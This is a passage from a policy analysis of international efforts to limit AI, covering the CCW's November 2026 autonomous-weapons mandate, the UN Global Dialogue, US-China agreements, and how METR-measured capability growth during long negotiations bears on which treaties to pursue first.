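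CCW members held a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count halfway through the conference. Campaigners' wider counts, which include statements in other forums, exceed 100. Two thirds of the CCW's 128 parties is 86 states. If nearly all of the 98 belong to the convention, they could have started treaty negotiations under a two-thirds rule like the one governments used for the Mine Ban Treaty.

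Under the CCW's consensus rule, the United States and Russia could stop them. JURIST reports that Russia raised procedural objections and cited its earlier paper arguing that the expert group must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. On 21 November the parties settled for a compromise under which the expert group will draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

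The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, Julien Thöni, defended this as a significant step forward. The group previously had to work out elements, and now it has to write a text. But the members have not settled the question that divided them in 2023, and any state can still block a binding protocol in 2028. Ratification would take more time. The CCW's most recent protocol, on explosive remnants of war, entered into force three years after states adopted it in November 2003. At that pace, a protocol adopted at the end of 2028 would bind its first members at the end of 2031, more than seventeen years after the first meeting.

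The best argument for the new mandate is that its supporters could take a finished draft to the General Assembly, as Australia did with the nuclear test ban in 1996. However, the countries most likely to use the weapons could still refuse to join.

### The UN's general forum

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, where governments, companies, researchers and campaigners discussed AI in general. Global Issues' *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026) reports that the next session will be in New York in May 2027. In June 2026, the UN's new scientific panel warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm" and was developing faster than governments could adapt.

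At the meeting in Geneva, Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a child safety pledge. Companies would not offer children an AI system without child-specific safety testing and independent oversight, would not let their systems generate sexual images of children, and would ensure that their systems connect distressed children to human help. Outsiders could test these specific limits, but the pledge does not address the military and development limits that divide the major powers.

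In November Guterres asked the Security Council for common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods to evaluate and verify their risks, Xinhua reports. Shared test methods would help almost any later agreement, because governments cannot enforce a limit on dangerous capabilities until they agree on how to measure them. So far, no state has to act on his request.

### How demanding the steps have been

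The last column of the table compares each step with the one before it in the same forum.

| Step | Binding? | Verifiable? | Costly to accept? | Harder than the last step? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden-Xi statement on nuclear weapons, November 2024 | No | No | Very little | No earlier limit |
| UN Global Dialogue, July 2026 | No | No commitments to check | No | First session |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | No | Only that the line works | Very little | No |
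| Trump-Xi understanding on military decisions, November 2026, as Bessent describes it | No | No | Depends on the meaning of "major" | Broader in subject, equally loose |
| CCW mandate on autonomous weapons, November 2026 | Undecided | Undecided | No | Slightly |

A government that planned to break a future limit could have accepted all five without changing its plans, so they fail the costly-signal test.

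The US-China steps have become broader but not firmer. The 2024 statement covered one decision that neither government wanted to hand to a machine. According to Bessent, the 2026 understanding extends human involvement to conventional war, where autonomous weapons offer a military advantage. That would be progress if the two governments wrote it down and defined its terms. They could start by stating whether a person must approve each target or only the whole operation.

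Supporters of separate agreements can fairly answer that nuclear arms control also began with small steps. The United States and the Soviet Union took nine years to get from the Hotline to limits on long-range missiles. By that precedent, the AI talks are not behind schedule.

Rivalry would also obstruct a comprehensive treaty. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says that the US and Chinese governments both want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI for global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

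### Whether the talks changed demand for harder limits

The evidence on public and political demand is thin, and most of it comes from people who had already taken a position. After the CCW conference, the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules and repeated its call for them. Stop Killer Robots criticised the compromise as a diluted mandate that would delay prohibitions. Three days later, Guterres again urged states to begin negotiating a treaty.

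Hesitant governments may react differently. Until the end of 2028, a foreign minister asked about autonomous weapons can point to the official drafting group, and a state that might have joined a separate treaty process can say it is waiting for the result. In the landmine case, the official talks ended with a weak protocol, so governments had no further result to wait for. The new CCW mandate keeps the official talks open for two more years, so it carries a greater risk of relieving pressure on governments than the landmine talks did.

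The September summit's effect on public opinion is harder to judge because so much else happened that month. Public concern was already rising before Trump and Xi met. An Anthropic researcher had resigned in protest at what he considered reckless risks, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had announced they were slowing their development. Any later change in opinion could have come from these events or from the incidents that led to them.

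A few people did use the September agreement to ask for more. In Caixin, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri called the incident channel a good first step and argued that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Bessent said the need to manage new kinds of risk would grow as the technology advanced. A small agreement can therefore give people an opening to propose the next one, but these statements are not evidence that either government has become more willing to accept it. Abiri thinks a belief now built into American policy is an obstacle.

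The channel could also reduce pressure by keeping incidents from the public. The governments have not said whether they will publish the warnings they exchange. If they keep them confidential, officials may learn more about AI failures while the public learns less. Requiring both governments to publish a summary after a fixed period would reduce this risk, but it might make them less willing to report incidents.

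### AI progress during a negotiation

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes in half of its attempts. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR estimated that time horizons, measured mostly on software tasks, double about every 3.6 months. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours.

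If a negotiation lasts *m* months and the trend continues, the time horizon grows by a factor of

2^(*m* ÷ 3.6)

During a one-year negotiation, the horizon would double 3.3 times, growing about tenfold. Over nine years, the length of the Law of the Sea conference, it would double 30 times, growing about a billionfold. The last column of the table shows the results if AI progresses at half this speed.

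| Negotiation | Length | Growth if horizons double every 3.6 months | Growth if they double every 7.2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two conventions after Chernobyl | 5 months | 2.6 times | 1.6 times |
| A one-year negotiation | 12 months | 10 times | 3.2 times |
| CCW drafting in 2027 and 2028 | 24 months | 100 times | 10 times |
| Law of the Sea conference | 108 months | 1.1 billion times | 33,000 times |

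At METR's rate, a 27-hour horizon would grow to about 270 hours (nearly seven working weeks) after one year and about 2,700 hours (well over a year of full-time work) after two. After nine years it would be more than 14 million working years. Nobody could test a model on such a task, and the number mainly shows that the trend cannot sensibly be extended that far.

The trend could fail much sooner. Developers have sustained the growth by spending more on chips, electricity and research, and they may run short of any of these. METR's figures rose from one hour to 27 in 20 months, which implies a doubling about every 4.2 months, but METR has moved to new and harder tasks, so the two measurements are not fully comparable. Progress could speed up as AI takes over more of the research. A treaty that limited training would also change the trend, as intended.

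A time horizon also does not measure danger. Succeeding half the time, though impressive in a test, is inadequate for running a power station. METR's software tasks have clear answers, while a general or a terrorist would want help with problems without them. A model with ten times the horizon is therefore not ten times as dangerous, and some risks may rise suddenly when a model passes a threshold.

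The comparison rests partly on measurements, not only on forecasts. The incident channel of September 2026 came 22 months after the nuclear statement of November 2024, and most of the measured growth in the time horizon from one hour to 27 hours took place between them. In the ten months between the first and second sessions of the UN dialogue, the horizon would grow about sevenfold at METR's rate and about 2.6 times at half that rate.

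### Which limits lose most from delay

Delay affects some red lines more than others. A rule that humans decide on nuclear launches would mean much the same in 2031 as in 2026, though the world would face the danger of a mistaken launch for five more years. Autonomous weapons become harder to ban as more armies buy them and train soldiers to rely on them. Once people have downloaded a model that can help make biological weapons, no later agreement can recall every copy. A ban on superintelligence may be worthless if someone has already built it.

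The order of negotiation therefore matters as much as the number of treaties. Suppose rules on AI incidents take six months to negotiate, a treaty on autonomous weapons takes two years, and a ban on superintelligence takes four. Suppose a single package covering all three takes five years, because negotiators need an extra year to trade concessions across the three issues. The table shows how many years would pass before states adopted each limit.

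| Method | Incident rules | Autonomous weapons | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate agreements, easiest first | 0.5 | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| Separate agreements, all started now | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| One package | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The package delays the incident rules by four and a half years, which is a long time to wait for rules that both governments already want. But it produces the ban on superintelligence a year and a half earlier than negotiating the easiest agreements first would. That advantage disappears if the package takes more than six and a half years, as the Law of the Sea conference did.

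Starting every negotiation now looks best in the table, but this assumes that governments can run several at once. Bessent and He have been handling AI alongside tariffs, rare earths and farm goods, and Yuyuan Tantian's source blamed the lack of detail in September on a shortage of time. Separate teams could help. The example also assumes that the United States and China would accept a ban on superintelligence without something in return on another subject. If they would not, the negotiation could fail however early it started.

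A comprehensive treaty is also more likely to go out of date while states negotiate it. If, in the third year of talks, models became able to do most AI research, negotiators would have to revise the limits on training, which could disrupt agreements they had already reached on weapons or trade. In a separate negotiation on training, they could revise those limits alone.

A limit on superintelligence or on AI that improves itself suffers most from delay, yet no official forum is negotiating one. By contrast, CCW members have a group, a task and a deadline for autonomous weapons. The US-China dialogue comes closest, since Bessent wants it to cover testing before release and the Chinese commentary calls for shared definitions of losing control. Officials could use those discussions to work out what a limit would measure while other teams continued with the incident channel.

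A temporary limit on training may also be worth negotiating first, even though it would be among the hardest to agree on. Most red lines do not slow AI development, so while countries negotiate them, developers keep getting closer to building the systems that a later limit is meant to prevent. Even a one- or two-year limit on training would give negotiators more time to work on the other agreements.
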